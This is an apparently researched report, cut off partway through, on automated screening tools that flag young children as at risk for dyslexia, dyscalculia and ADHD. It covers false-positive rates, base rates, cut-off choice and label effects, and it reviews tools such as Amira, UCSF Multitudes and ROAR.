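# Labelling effects and false positives when automated tools flag children as at risk for learning disabilities

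## What a risk flag is and how schools use it

Many schools now give every young child a short test, often on a tablet, to find those who may have dyslexia, dyscalculia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Testing a whole group when most of its members have no known problem is called screening. The software flags a child as "at risk" if they score below a set cut-off. This flag is a prediction based on a few minutes of work, and it is sometimes wrong. A false positive is a child who is flagged but neither has the condition nor later develops it.

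Extra teaching might help a flagged child whether or not the flag was right. But teachers and parents who hear that a child is at risk may also begin to expect less of that child. Researchers call this a label effect, meaning a change in how people judge or treat a child that comes from the label alone, while the child's behaviour stays the same.

### Dyslexia, dyscalculia and ADHD

The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) defines dyslexia as word reading or spelling that is slow, inaccurate or both, and that remains so despite teaching that works for the child's classmates. *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children*, a meta-analysis of studies up to 2021, gives a pooled estimate of 7.1% of primary school children worldwide (9.2% of boys and 4.7% of girls). Other estimates are much lower or higher. In Italy, researchers tested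 nearly 10,000 pupils aged eight to ten in two rounds at school and sent those who still looked dyslexic to specialist centres for a third. They confirmed dyslexia in 3.5%, according to *The lost children*. NASBE, the association of US state boards of education, puts the share at nearly one child in five.

Dyscalculia is a marked difficulty in learning numbers and arithmetic that is not due to low IQ, poor sight or hearing, or a lack of schooling. Researchers have studied it much less than dyslexia, and *Boosting executive functions and math abilities in adolescents with dyscalculia* cites estimates that it affects from 1.3% to 13.8% of children. The estimates vary partly because researchers use different cutoffs. *Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity* describes a study that found dyscalculia in 4.9% of children when it counted those who scored at least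 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) below average. The figure rose to 12.9% when the study counted everyone at least one standard deviation below average.

ADHD is a lasting pattern of inattention, or of restless and impulsive behaviour, that gets in the way of a child's life at school and at home. Strictly speaking, it is not a learning disability. US federal law reserves the term "specific learning disability" for disorders of listening, speaking, reading, writing and maths (Schwartz, 2026, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Bill Advances*, *Education Week*). This report covers ADHD because it often occurs with dyslexia and because screening for it also uses a score, a cut-off and a flag. *A systematic meta-review of systematic reviews on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* cites a pooled prevalence of 7.2% among children and adolescents, from 175 studies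 with more than a million participants. *Incidence, prevalence, and global burden of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 1990 to 2021* estimates a global prevalence of only 1.78% among people under 20 in 2021. It attributes much of the gap to its use of studies that counted "hyperkinetic disorder", a narrower and more severe diagnosis.

Reading skill varies continuously, with most children near the middle and no natural break at which dyslexia begins. The International Dyslexia Association leaves the choice of a cut-point to practitioners, researchers and policymakers. Dyscalculia is less settled, and *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* lists whether it is a distinct disorder or the lower end of a continuum of ability as an open question. Prevalence estimates for dyscalculia and ADHD change with the criteria used. This fits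 a continuum but does not prove one, since imprecise measurement of a distinct condition would have the same effect. Schools face much the same problem either way, because many children score close to the cut-point and a child just below it differs very little from a child just above.

The line also depends on how dyslexia is defined. Until 2025 the association described dyslexia as often "unexpected" given a child's other abilities, and many schools still look for a gap between IQ and reading before they recognise it. *What a New Dyslexia Definition Could Mean for Schools* (Schwartz, 2025) reports the dispute over dropping that word. Charles Haynes, who co-chaired the group that revised the definition, points to two decades of research in which children with below-average IQs had much the same reading and spelling difficulties as everyone else. Bennett Shaywitz of Yale replies that without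 the IQ comparison schools will overlook gifted children who read adequately but far below their potential. A bill that a US Senate committee approved by 12 votes to 10 in July 2026 would write the older idea into federal law. Until the question is settled, the same flag can be correct under one definition and a false positive under another.

### Screening and diagnosis

A diagnosis is a qualified person's finding, after individual assessment, that a child has a named condition. Under the current edition of the American psychiatric manual, a diagnosis of dyscalculia requires difficulties that have lasted at least six months and impair the child's life in several settings. A ten-minute test cannot establish either. According to *Universal Screening for Dyslexia Isn't Enough* (Heubeck, 2023), a dyslexia evaluation involves educational tests, checks of sight and hearing, and accounts from teachers,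 parents and the family doctor. Most US public school systems employ nobody qualified to make the diagnosis. A private evaluation can cost several thousand dollars, which health insurance rarely covers, and the school may still reject the result.

A low score can have many causes. The child may be new to English, may have missed weeks of school with ear infections, or may not have learned any letters yet. Missouri's director of literacy told Heubeck that in schools with poor reading instruction, dyslexia screening is likely to find signs of risk in about half of all pupils. She offered no data, but the explanation is plausible, because children who have not been taught to read look much like children who cannot learn to. For this reason, Gaab, Catts and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining IDA's New Definition of Dyslexia*, warn against treating every struggling reader as dyslexic. They ask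 for evidence of persistent difficulties, interpreted in light of the teaching the child has had.

Designers of screening tools tend to favour sensitivity, the share of children with the problem whom a tool catches, and accept that some flagged children will need no extra help, according to *California's Adoption of Reading Difficulties Risk Screening* (Siebert, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the state's schools.

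A flag differs from both a diagnosis and a label. A label is any category attached to a child that other people know about, and it can come from a flag, a diagnosis or a school record. A flag stored in a database becomes a label only when someone reads it, such as a teacher opening the class report. The California Department of Education's *Screening for Risk of Reading Difficulties FAQs* state that schools may not use a screening result to hold a child back a year, choose pupils for gifted programmes or identify a child as disabled, though they may use it to recommend a fuller evaluation. Such rules govern official decisions but not what a teacher privately concludes.

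### From the test to a referral

Suppose a five-year-old girl starts kindergarten in Tennessee. Schools there screen every pupil from kindergarten to 8th grade three times a year, according to the Tennessee Center for the Study and Treatment of Dyslexia, so her first test will probably come in September. On a tablet, she names letters, matches them to sounds and picks out words that rhyme. The four tests of this sort that California has approved take between three and seventeen minutes. The adult beside her may be her own teacher, a reading specialist or a trained aide. The software compares her score with other children's and flags her as at risk. At this point, only the adult who gave the test and her class teacher know.

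The school then sends a letter home. In California, for example, schools must give parents the result within 45 calendar days and explain how to interpret it and what the school will do next. OCDE's *California K–2 Reading Screener*, a planning guide for schools in Orange County, includes a letter that places each child in one of four bands, from "Above" to "Far Below". The girl's parents now know her result, and they may or may not tell her.

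The school then puts her in a small reading group. Tennessee uses tiered support, also called response to intervention, in which children who score low get increasingly intensive extra teaching. Tier 1 is the ordinary class lessons that every pupil has. A child below the 25th percentile also gets Tier 2 lessons on the skills she lacks, and a child below the 10th percentile can go straight to Tier 3, the most intensive small-group teaching. The school may also test the girl for characteristics of dyslexia, such as trouble with spelling or with naming things quickly. The Tier 2 threshold includes far more children than have dyslexia by most estimates, because it is meant to find pupils who need extra teaching for any reason. The teacher who runs the group now knows about the flag, and although nobody has told her classmates, they can see who goes to the extra lessons.

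If the flagged child catches up by spring, she leaves the group and the matter may end there. If she makes too little progress even after more intense and different teaching, the school may refer her for an evaluation. The specialists who assess her and decide whether she has a specific learning disability then see the flag too. Schools are not allowed to use the tiers as a reason to delay or refuse that evaluation. Some people never see the flag. California, for instance, does not require districts to send screening results to the state education department.

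Schools often fall short of this sequence. Ola Ozernov-Palchik, John Gabrieli and colleagues surveyed about 250 teachers and reading specialists in 39 US states, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported the results in October 2025. Only 44% of the teachers said that their school had a formal process for planning help after screening. About half were not confident that children who needed extra teaching got it. The researchers recruited through social media, so the sample may lean towards dissatisfied teachers, but the figures still suggest that many flags lead to little further action.

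### Where the law requires screening

In November 2025 Schwartz counted 34 US states that require schools to screen for dyslexia in the early grades. Larger figures usually include more than screening requirements. Every state except Hawaii has some kind of dyslexia law, and 43 states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies on evidence-based reading instruction by August 2026, according to *Which States Have Passed 'Science of Reading' Laws?* (Schwartz, 2022), a tracker that *Education Week* keeps up to date. Many of those measures cover teacher training or textbooks but not screening. The screening mandates concern reading, so a child's difficulties with numbers or attention are more likely to be noticed in other ways.

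California adopted mandatory screening late and is the largest recent case. Since the 2025–26 school year, its public schools have had to screen every pupil in kindergarten, 1st grade and 2nd grade once a year, unless a parent opts out in writing. Schools must notify parents at least 15 calendar days beforehand. If the test flags a child, the school must provide support suited to the difficulty, which can include tutoring, closer monitoring or further assessment.

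California changed the timing of its mandated screening after one year. In July, the California Department of Education told districts in its *Update to Screening for Risk of Reading Difficulties Requirements and Implementation Funding* (2026) that they may no longer give the test to kindergarten pupils before the 91st day of school, about halfway through the year. Under the amended law, schools must also consider whether children have had enough teaching in basic reading skills for the test to be valid. The mandated screen could therefore not produce a September flag like the one in Tennessee, although districts may still run other tests earlier. The legislature set aside $40 million to help schools carry out the screening in 2026–27.

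In July 2026 a Senate committee voted 20 to 2 for the READ Act, which would require states that receive a $194 million federal literacy grant to screen young children and help those who need it. Schools in those states would also have to notify parents when a child is at risk, as a condition of the grant. Currently, 23 states receive it.

### The case for screening early

Before these laws, many schools watched struggling six-year-olds and hoped they would catch up. Heubeck reports that educators commonly did nothing more until 3rd grade. Critics call this practice "wait to fail" because a child had to fall well behind before getting help. Two or three years of struggling with reading can lower a child's confidence and hold back vocabulary and general knowledge, much of which comes through reading.

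The evidence for acting sooner varies in quality. *Kindergartners' Math and Reading Scores Can Predict Their 3rd Grade Performance* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that children who start kindergarten behind in reading and maths are unlikely to catch up by 3rd grade. This suggests early scores are useful for screening, but it doesn't show that early help changes the outcome. A 2017 study by Maureen Lovett and colleagues is more directly relevant. *Beyond the "Wait-to-Fail" Model* (Knobel) cites its finding that intervention in 1st or 2nd grade was twice as effective as in 3rd grade or later. Knobel adds that a wrong flag does little harm, since the phonics lessons a flagged child receives benefit almost any beginning reader, whereas a missed child loses the best years for learning. The argument is strong if the extra lessons are good and the flag itself does no damage, but neither is certain. A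 federal evaluation in 2015 found that 1st graders who received reading interventions did worse than similar children who did not.

The mandates have a mixed record. Hu, a research scientist at the University at Albany, and colleagues Kristin Sayeski and Paul Morgan compared 4th-grade reading scores before and after dyslexia laws took effect in 47 states, using national tests from 2003 to 2022. More than half the states showed no significant change in how many pupils they identified with reading-related learning disabilities. Identified pupils' scores rose significantly in only four states and fell in many others. Before-and-after trends are weak evidence about cause, particularly here, because a law that changes which children are identified also changes whose scores go into the average. Hu's explanation is that many states required the tests without funding the teaching that should follow.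 In the states that improved, such as Mississippi and Arizona, schools had to give flagged children extra reading instruction.

### Information, label and help

A flag can change what people know about a child, how they see the child, and what help the child gets. Each change can occur without the others, but they often happen together, which makes it easy to credit or blame the flag for all of them. A teacher who has listened to a boy stumble over letters for a month may learn nothing new from his score, but the score may be what gets him a place in the reading group. Parents may receive a worrying letter from a school that has no reading group to offer. A school with enough staff could teach every child in small groups without sending letters or putting any child in a category.

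Research on special education shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the support that comes with it. In *Special Education Substantially Improves Learning*, Goodman, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) followed pupils in Massachusetts, Indiana and Connecticut from before their schools classified them as needing special education until several years after. Scores fell before the classification and rose sharply once individual support began. Within three years they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations above the level implied by the earlier trend. This gain reflects the combined effect of the label and the support. If the label did some harm, the support more than made up for it, and the same teaching without the label could have produced a larger gain. If the label helped, for instance by making teachers more patient, it caused part of the gain. These children had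 also been through a full evaluation, so the result does not carry over directly to a five-year-old who has only been flagged as at risk.

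## How many flagged children are false positives

Even with a good screening tool, most flagged children can be false positives. Children without dyslexia far outnumber children with it, so a tool that wrongly flags a modest share of children without dyslexia can produce more false positives than true positives, while detecting most of those who do have it.

Suppose that 1,000 children take a reading screen and 100 of them, or 10%, have the problem it tests for. This 10% is the base rate. The screen has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its specificity, the share of children without the problem whom it does not flag, is 80%, so it clears 720 of the other 900 and wrongly flags 180.

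| | Has the problem | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 flagged children, 90 have the problem. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who have the problem, is therefore 33%, and the other two thirds of flags are false positives. A flagged child has a one in three chance of dyslexia, though a parent who hears that a test is "90% sensitive" may think the chance is 90%. The tool is much more reliable when it clears a child, whose chance of having the problem falls from one in ten before the test to one in 73.

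These assumptions are generous. *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students* (Goodrich, Fitton and colleagues, 2026) cites 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the levels researchers often recommend for early literacy screens. *A narrative review of school-based screening tools for dyslexia among students* (Bakhti, Fonseka and colleagues, 2025) found 16 studies of screening in schools, but only five reported sensitivity or specificity. One of the five reached 90% sensitivity, with 70% specificity.

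In an Austrian study, *Predicting Word Reading Deficits Using an App-Based Screening Tool at School Entry*, Schöfl, Steinmair and colleagues (2022) tested first graders with a tablet app in their first weeks at school and gave them a standard word-reading test at the end of the year. They counted children below about the 16th percentile as slow readers. The percentages they report imply that 52 of about 295 children (nearly 18%) were slow readers, and that the app had flagged 107 children, of whom 42 were slow readers and 65 (61%) were false positives. The researchers chose the app's cut-off for flagging using the same children, so it would probably do a little worse with new ones.

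### The effect of the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the table, and it is easiest to use with odds. At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a child has the problem are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the amount by which a flag multiplies those odds. It equals the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected children whom the tool flags:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5

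odds after a flag = 1/9 × 4.5 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three. Schöfl and colleagues class a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 as a small change and one of 10 or more as a large change, so their app's ratio of 3.0 is a small change. For half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 10%, the ratio would have to be 9, so a tool with 90% sensitivity would also need 90% specificity.

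The likelihood ratio describes the tool, and the base rate describes the children who take the test. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 80%, the results for 1,000 children vary widely with the base rate:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Italian school study) | 32 | 193 | 14% |
| 7.1% (pooled worldwide estimate) | 64 | 186 | 26% |
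| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 20% (roughly NASBE's figure) | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 50% (half the sample affected) | 450 | 100 | 82% |

The bottom row matters to a school choosing a tool, because a developer who recruits as many children with dyslexia as without can honestly report that 82% of the tool's flags were right, even though most of them would be wrong in an ordinary school. Such a sample can also inflate sensitivity and specificity, because it tends to leave out borderline children, who are the hardest to classify. Some manuals for spoken-language screens report high accuracy from samples of this kind, according to *Promoting Reading Achievement in Children With Developmental Language Disorders*, and it is not yet clear whether the figures hold when a whole school takes the test.

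*ASD-FEAT* (2026), a study of automated autism prediction from videos of infants, corrected for this by recalculating its results for a general population in which 3.2% of children are autistic. In that population, 12% to 13% of flags would be right. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, so the system was nearly as good as the imaginary reading screen, but its flags would be wrong more often because autism is rarer.

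Overall accuracy, the share of all children whom a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide for the same reason. Researchers who use AI to detect dyslexia from eye movements typically report accuracies from about 80% to above 95%, according to *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening*. The imaginary reading screen classifies 810 of 1,000 children correctly, an accuracy of 81%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

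Most flags can be correct where reading problems are very common. In *Prevalence of undiagnosed dyslexia in African-American primary school children*, Cassidy, Reggio and colleagues (2023) had teachers at two New Orleans charter schools fill in a short questionnaire about each of 246 young pupils, more than 90% of whom came from low-income families. The questionnaire flagged 121 of them (49%). The researchers tested 92 of the flagged children individually and judged that 57 (62%) had a profile consistent with dyslexia. Seven clearly did not, another seven spoke Spanish as their first language, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 21. False positives made up between 8% and 38% of the tested children, depending on how one counts the uncertain cases. The questionnaire may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because one of the researchers, Sally Shaywitz, developed it,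 and the team decided by consensus which children were dyslexic. They tested no unflagged children, so nobody knows how many children with dyslexia the questionnaire missed.

Base rates can also differ between groups of children in the data used to build a tool. In *GRAPHOS re-examined*, Sudha and Murali (2026) found that one language group in a widely used dataset of game-based tests had 4.7 times the dyslexia rate of another. When their model could use demographic details, its false-positive rate differed twelvefold between the groups.

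### Moving the cut-off

The scores of children with and without the problem overlap, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. A stricter cut-off flags fewer unaffected children and misses more affected ones. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. The imaginary reading screen would then give these results for 1,000 children at a base rate of 10%:

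| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed children | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 60% | 97% | 60 | 27 | 40 | 69% |
| Strict | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| Original | 90% | 80% | 90 | 180 | 10 | 33% |
| Lenient | 95% | 68% | 95 | 288 | 5 | 25% |

As the cut-off loosens, each additional child found comes with more wrong flags. Moving from the strict cut-off to the original one finds ten more children and adds 90 wrong flags, or nine for each child. Moving from the original to the lenient cut-off finds only five more and adds 108 wrong flags, or nearly 22 for each.

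A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off for every possible cut-off. Its vertical axis is sensitivity and its horizontal axis is the share of unaffected children whom the tool flags. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so strict that the tool flags nobody, to the top right, where it is so lenient that the tool flags everybody. For a good tool, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the most extreme scores belong mostly to affected children, and then flattens. A tool that flagged children at random would produce a diagonal line.

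The area under the curve summarises all this in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect tool. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the problem gets a score indicating higher risk than a randomly chosen child without it. Goodrich and colleagues cite 0.85 as a recommended minimum, and the Austrian app had an area of 0.78. The imaginary screen would have an area of about 0.93, which researchers usually rate as excellent, yet two thirds of its flags are wrong at the original cut-off. The area does not depend on the base rate, so a school cannot use it alone to predict how many of its flags will be false.

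### Where the cut-off should go

The best cut-off depends on what happens to a child after a flag, but designers often start from a target for sensitivity. Schöfl and colleagues, for example, set theirs at 80% and accepted the resulting specificity.

Let B be the net benefit of flagging a child who has the problem, compared with not flagging that child. Let H be the net harm of flagging a child who does not have it. If p is the chance that a particular child has the problem, given the child's score, then flagging that child brings a benefit of B with probability p and a harm of H with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

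p × B − (1 − p) × H

and this is above zero when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

A school should therefore flag a child whose chance of having the problem exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of flagging a child who doesn't have the problem and B is the benefit of flagging one who does. The school only needs to estimate the ratio of H to B, not the absolute size of either. It shouldn't add a separate penalty for missing a child, because a missed child loses exactly B, and the penalty would count that loss twice.

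Suppose a flag leads to ten minutes of extra phonics a day. An unaffected child loses a little time from other lessons, while an affected child may gain a great deal. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, extra phonics is worthwhile for any child whose chance of having the problem is above 1/21, or about 5%. At a base rate of 10%, the average child is above this threshold, so teaching extra phonics to everyone would be better than teaching it to no one. Screening is better still, because the 730 children it doesn't flag have only a 1.4% chance of having the problem and can spend the time on something else. If each wrong flag does one unit of harm, screening has a net benefit of 1,620 units (90 × 20 − 180), compared with 1,100 for teaching all 1,000 children.

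Now suppose that a flag sends the child to a special school. A wrong referral could take a child away from friends and ordinary lessons for years. If this harm is three times the benefit of a correct referral, the threshold is 75%, well above a flagged child's 33% chance of having the problem. All four cut-offs, even the very strict one, would do more harm than good. Raising the chance from 10% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 27, so no school should make such a decision without a second-stage assessment, a further test for flagged children only.

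The ratios in these two cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The rule is still clear when a flag brings no help, because B is then close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and even a slight harm is reason enough not to flag. The MIT survey of teachers suggests that some schools may be in this position.

The rule can also be used to work out the judgement behind an existing cut-off. The Austrian app expresses each child's score as a probability of slow reading and flags children above 0.195. That cut-off makes sense if a correct flag does about four times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. The ratio is approximate because the statistical method pulls the probabilities towards the average. It follows from the researchers' sensitivity target, and they did not set out to choose it. A lower cut-off would probably be better if flagged children only get a few minutes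 of extra phonics, but 0.195 would be much too low for a referral to a special school.

### What counts as a false positive

The calculations so far assume that a child either has the problem or does not. Reading ability is continuous, so researchers have to choose a cutoff on the reference standard, the later test or assessment used to judge whether each flag was right. *Screening for Dyslexia* (Petscher, Fien and colleagues, 2019) gives the 20th percentile of a standard reading test as an example. With that cutoff, a flagged child who later scores at the 21st percentile counts as a false positive, just like one who scores at the 90th. The child at the 21st percentile reads worse than almost four fifths of other children and might well have needed the help.

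The number of apparent false positives also depends on which test researchers check a screen against. Petscher and colleagues cite a study in which 995 children took several standard reading comprehension tests. Of the children in the lowest tenth on one test, only 39% to 56% were also in the lowest tenth on another. Even a screen that predicted one of these tests perfectly would seem to make many mistakes if researchers checked it against a different one.

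Goodrich and colleagues measured how the base rate of reading difficulty changes with the cutoff used to define it. They followed 220 bilingual children from kindergarten to 1st grade and counted each child's reading score in whichever language was stronger, Spanish or English. Among the 97 children in English-only classes, 42% had a reading difficulty if the cutoff was one standard deviation below average, 24% if it was 1.5 and 10% if it was two. If a screen had 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity at every cutoff, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 77% to 58% and then to 34%, even though the children's reading had not changed. In practice, the screen's sensitivity and specificity would change too. The researchers chose 1.5 standard deviations for these children and one for children taught in both languages, because each gave a figure close to the 20% of pupils whom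 schools usually support.

Even when everyone agrees on the line, people use "false positive" for three different outcomes.

The lack of a diagnosis is weak evidence that a flag was wrong, because many children are never evaluated. In New Orleans, for example, researchers could not get parents' consent to test 29 of the 121 flagged children. Counting every undiagnosed child as a false positive would overstate how often a tool is wrong.

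Other flagged children learn to read well without extra help, but they may still have been at risk. *Reading disorders and dyslexia* describes a Finnish study in which dyslexia in the family raised a child's probability of reading disability, while early skill at naming letters lowered it considerably. A child can therefore have a real risk and a strength that offsets it. If three children each have a one in three chance of dyslexia and one develops it, the tool was right about the risk for all three, even though two count as false positives. Some struggling readers also catch up. *Dyslexia Myths*, a web page from Nadine Gaab's research group, cites a study in which 70% of below-average readers of German in 1st grade were still below average in 8th grade. The page uses the figure to show that most children do not grow out of reading problems, but it also means that 30% reached at least an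 average level.

The last group read well later because the flag got them help. These children are true positives, yet most studies would count them as false positives. In an Italian study, *The Submerged Dyslexia Iceberg*, the screen flagged 12 of the 13 children who already had a dyslexia diagnosis. The researchers thought the other child scored better because of a course of treatment the child had just finished.

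Effective extra teaching can make a tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose the teaching brings 30 of the 90 correctly flagged children up to the normal range before they take the reference test. Researchers would then record 60 correct flags and 210 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value would fall from 33% to 22%. *Predicting response to early reading intervention for children at risk for dyslexia* describes research in which children flagged by a test at the end of kindergarten received help and took reading tests at the end of 1st grade. A child who read normally by then might have been a false positive or might have caught up because of the help, and researchers cannot tell which from the child's score. To estimate how many there were of each, they need a comparison group of similar flagged children who received no extra help.

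### Do screeners wrongly flag half of unaffected children?

Some critics of dyslexia screening claim that school tests wrongly flag at least half of the children who have no problem. This is different from claiming that at least half of the flagged children have no problem, though the two are easy to confuse. The imaginary screen flags 20% of unaffected children, but 67% of the children it flags are unaffected.

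The claim that single tests flag half of all unaffected children, a specificity of 50%, is too strong as a general statement. The two highest specificities in the review by Bakhti and colleagues were 81% and 70%, so those tools flagged 19% and 30% of unaffected children. The Austrian app flagged 27%. The review also included a behaviour checklist from Hong Kong with a specificity of 33%, which flagged two out of three unaffected children. Most of the studies in the review gave no figures, and their tools may be worse.

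The claim is closer to the truth in two situations. The first is the start of kindergarten, when many children score at or near the bottom of a reading test because nobody has taught them to read yet. Petscher and colleagues warn that this produces very high false-positive rates, which is a good argument for California's decision to wait until halfway through the year. The second is repeated testing. If a school screened three times a year with 80% specificity, and the errors each time were independent, 49% of unaffected children would be wrongly flagged at least once that year. The real figure would be lower because the same children tend to score badly each time.

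With most school tools, most of the children flagged are false positives. In the Austrian study, 61% of the flags were wrong. At the worldwide base rate of 7.1%, about 74% of flagged children would be false positives even if a tool met the recommended 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

### The cost of missing a child

Supporters of screening, including Knobel, reply that missed children are harmed more than wrongly flagged ones. Petscher and colleagues likewise regard false positives mainly as a drain on resources and misses as perhaps the more serious error. *Early Detection of Dyslexia Risk Development of Brief, Teacher-Administered Screens* describes tests of three to five minutes whose developers deliberately kept misses low and accepted that more children who would go on to read normally would be flagged. Goodrich and colleagues also cite the argument that wrong flags do little harm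 under tiered support, because teachers soon notice that a child is coping and send the child back to ordinary lessons.

The case for tolerating false positives still has gaps. Writing for Landmark School, Nadine Gaab points out that children with dyslexia have more symptoms of anxiety and depression than children without it and are less likely to finish high school. An earlier flag might remove only part of these differences, and only that part belongs in B. A miss may also be temporary, since a teacher may notice the difficulty or the school may screen again in winter.

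False positives can also hurt the children whom screening is meant to help. If the 270 flagged children worked in groups of five for ten minutes a day, teachers would spend a total of nine hours a day on them, and two thirds of the places would go to children without the problem. A school with a fixed number of reading teachers would have to make the groups larger or the lessons shorter, so the 90 affected children would benefit less.

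A wrong flag takes up staff time, and it can also have label effects. Petscher and colleagues advise schools to check whether a tool's developers have documented side effects for children whom the tool misidentifies. These effects could decide whether screening is worthwhile. The imaginary screen correctly flags 90 children and wrongly flags 180, so if a wrong flag does half as much harm as a correct flag does good, the school would do just as well not to screen.

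## How the tools produce a flag, and which children they get wrong

Every screening tool turns something a child does into a number and compares it with a cut-off. Most count correct answers or measure speed. Others use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in many past examples that go with a reading or attention problem. Some of these tools use it to score a recording, for instance by identifying which words a child read correctly. Others use it to combine several scores into one estimate of risk.

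### Reading tests

Amira is a commercial reading test that children take by speaking to a computer. They name letters, repeat made-up words or say "cup" without its first sound, and older children read a passage aloud. Machine-learning software marks the answers. The program combines the marks into an overall score and compares it with those of other children in the same grade at the same time of year. Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide* (2025) recommends flagging every child below the 30th percentile.

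The company checked this cut-off on about 8,200 kindergartners, nearly three quarters of them from one Maryland school district. It counted children as having a reading difficulty if they scored below the 20th percentile on a standard reading test at the end of the year. The autumn screen had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 80% for kindergartners, and 82% and 87% for 1st graders. The company tried a handful of cut-offs on these children and kept the best one, but with so many children this should inflate the figures only slightly.

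The figures are for low reading scores, not dyslexia. If a fifth of kindergartners have low scores, about half of the autumn flags are right. A cut-off at the 30th percentile flags about 30% of children, while an estimated 7.1% of children worldwide have dyslexia. Even if the tool flagged every child with dyslexia, only about 24% of flagged children would have it.

Marketing figures are higher. HMH, a publisher that promotes Amira to schools, cites University of Texas research for an accuracy rate of over 99%, while the technical guide gives an overall accuracy between 80% and 90% for kindergarten to 3rd grade. The company's web page *Early Detection* advertises sensitivity and specificity above 80% across all student groups, which does not fit the 77% for kindergartners in autumn.

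Amira Learning also compared the software's marks with those of experienced teachers and found correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The agreement is close, but a correlation does not show a constant bias. If the software counted two words too few for every child with a certain accent, those children would stay in the same order and the correlation within that group would be just as high.

Outsiders cannot easily look for such a bias. Makers of commercial systems do not disclose how their software recognises speech or how well it does on standard tests, according to *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the design of a reading screener built at Berkeley. By training existing software on recordings of children, the team cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 8.8% and its error rate for individual speech sounds from 41.7% to 23%. If the 8.8% of errors all fell on words that the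 child had read correctly, a slow reader who got 40 words right would lose three or four, which could push a borderline child below the cut-off. The team tested only the speech recognition, so KIRA's sensitivity and specificity as a screener are not yet known.

KIRA automates two tasks like those in UCSF Multitudes, a free screener for California's public schools. In Multitudes, a teacher tests one child at a time on linked devices, in about ten minutes. Kindergartners name letters, name pictures, name familiar objects as fast as they can and work out what is left of a word when a sound is removed. Multitudes' *Technical Manual* reports that more than 5,000 children took part in developing the tasks. A logistic regression turns the four scores into a probability that the child will have reading difficulty by the end of the same school year. It weights each task by how well that task predicted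 reading in earlier children. This is about the simplest form of machine learning, and anyone can see how much each task counts.

Multitudes' *Approach to Screening Model Building and Evaluation* sets targets of more than 80% for sensitivity and 70% for specificity. If a tool just met these targets and 10% of children had a reading difficulty, 23% of the children it flagged would have one.

ROAR, from Stanford University, does not require the child to speak. Its main test briefly shows a string of letters, and the child decides whether it is a real word. *Rapid online assessment of reading ability* reports that scores on the original test had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard reading test given in person by a trained examiner. The researchers then selected the most useful words for a 76-item version, which takes two to three minutes and has a reliability of 0.95, where 1 means perfectly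 consistent scores. *ROAR-CAT* (Ma, Richie-Halford and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that chooses each new item based on the child's earlier answers. ROAR is essentially a plain scored test, although some of its developers' other tests use artificial intelligence.

Two California school districts gave their pupils both ROAR and FastBridge, another reading screener, which an adult gives to each child individually. ROAR's *Validity* counts a child as having a problem if FastBridge rated the child "high risk". With the cut-off set to catch 90% of these children, the word test had a specificity of 78% among about 1,200 2nd graders, 80% among a similar number of 1st graders, and only 57% among 102 kindergartners. ROAR's tests of letters and speech sounds, which suit children who cannot read words yet, worked better for kindergartners.

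A second study used a tougher reference standard, the Woodcock-Johnson, which psychologists often use to diagnose dyslexia. Among 286 children in kindergarten to 2nd grade, ROAR flagged 92% of those who scored below the 25th percentile and 20% of the others (a specificity of 80%). The families had volunteered for research at a university laboratory, and only 13% of the children were poor readers by the Woodcock-Johnson. In both studies, the researchers calculated sensitivity and specificity from the same children's scores they had used to set the cut-off.

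### Eye movements, spelling and handwriting

An eye tracker records where a reader's eyes rest and for how long. Struggling readers pause more often and for longer, and look back more, and machine-learning software can pick out these patterns. In the best-known study in children, Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues (2016) recorded 185 children aged nine and ten in Sweden while they read. The software identified poor readers with a sensitivity and specificity of about 96%. However, the researchers had compared 97 of the weakest readers in a group of more than 2,000 with 88 ordinary readers, so the study included almost no borderline cases.

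Since then, the software has improved more than the evidence for it. *Fixation Sequences as Time Series* (Huber, Reich and Jäger, 2026) treats a reader's gaze as a curve over time and measures its shape. Adding these measurements to earlier methods improved the detection of dyslexia in laboratory recordings of people reading Danish. The company Lexplore already sells eye tracking to schools, but as a reading assessment. According to *Reading Challenges Revealed* (Jones, 2025), it does not explicitly screen for dyslexia.

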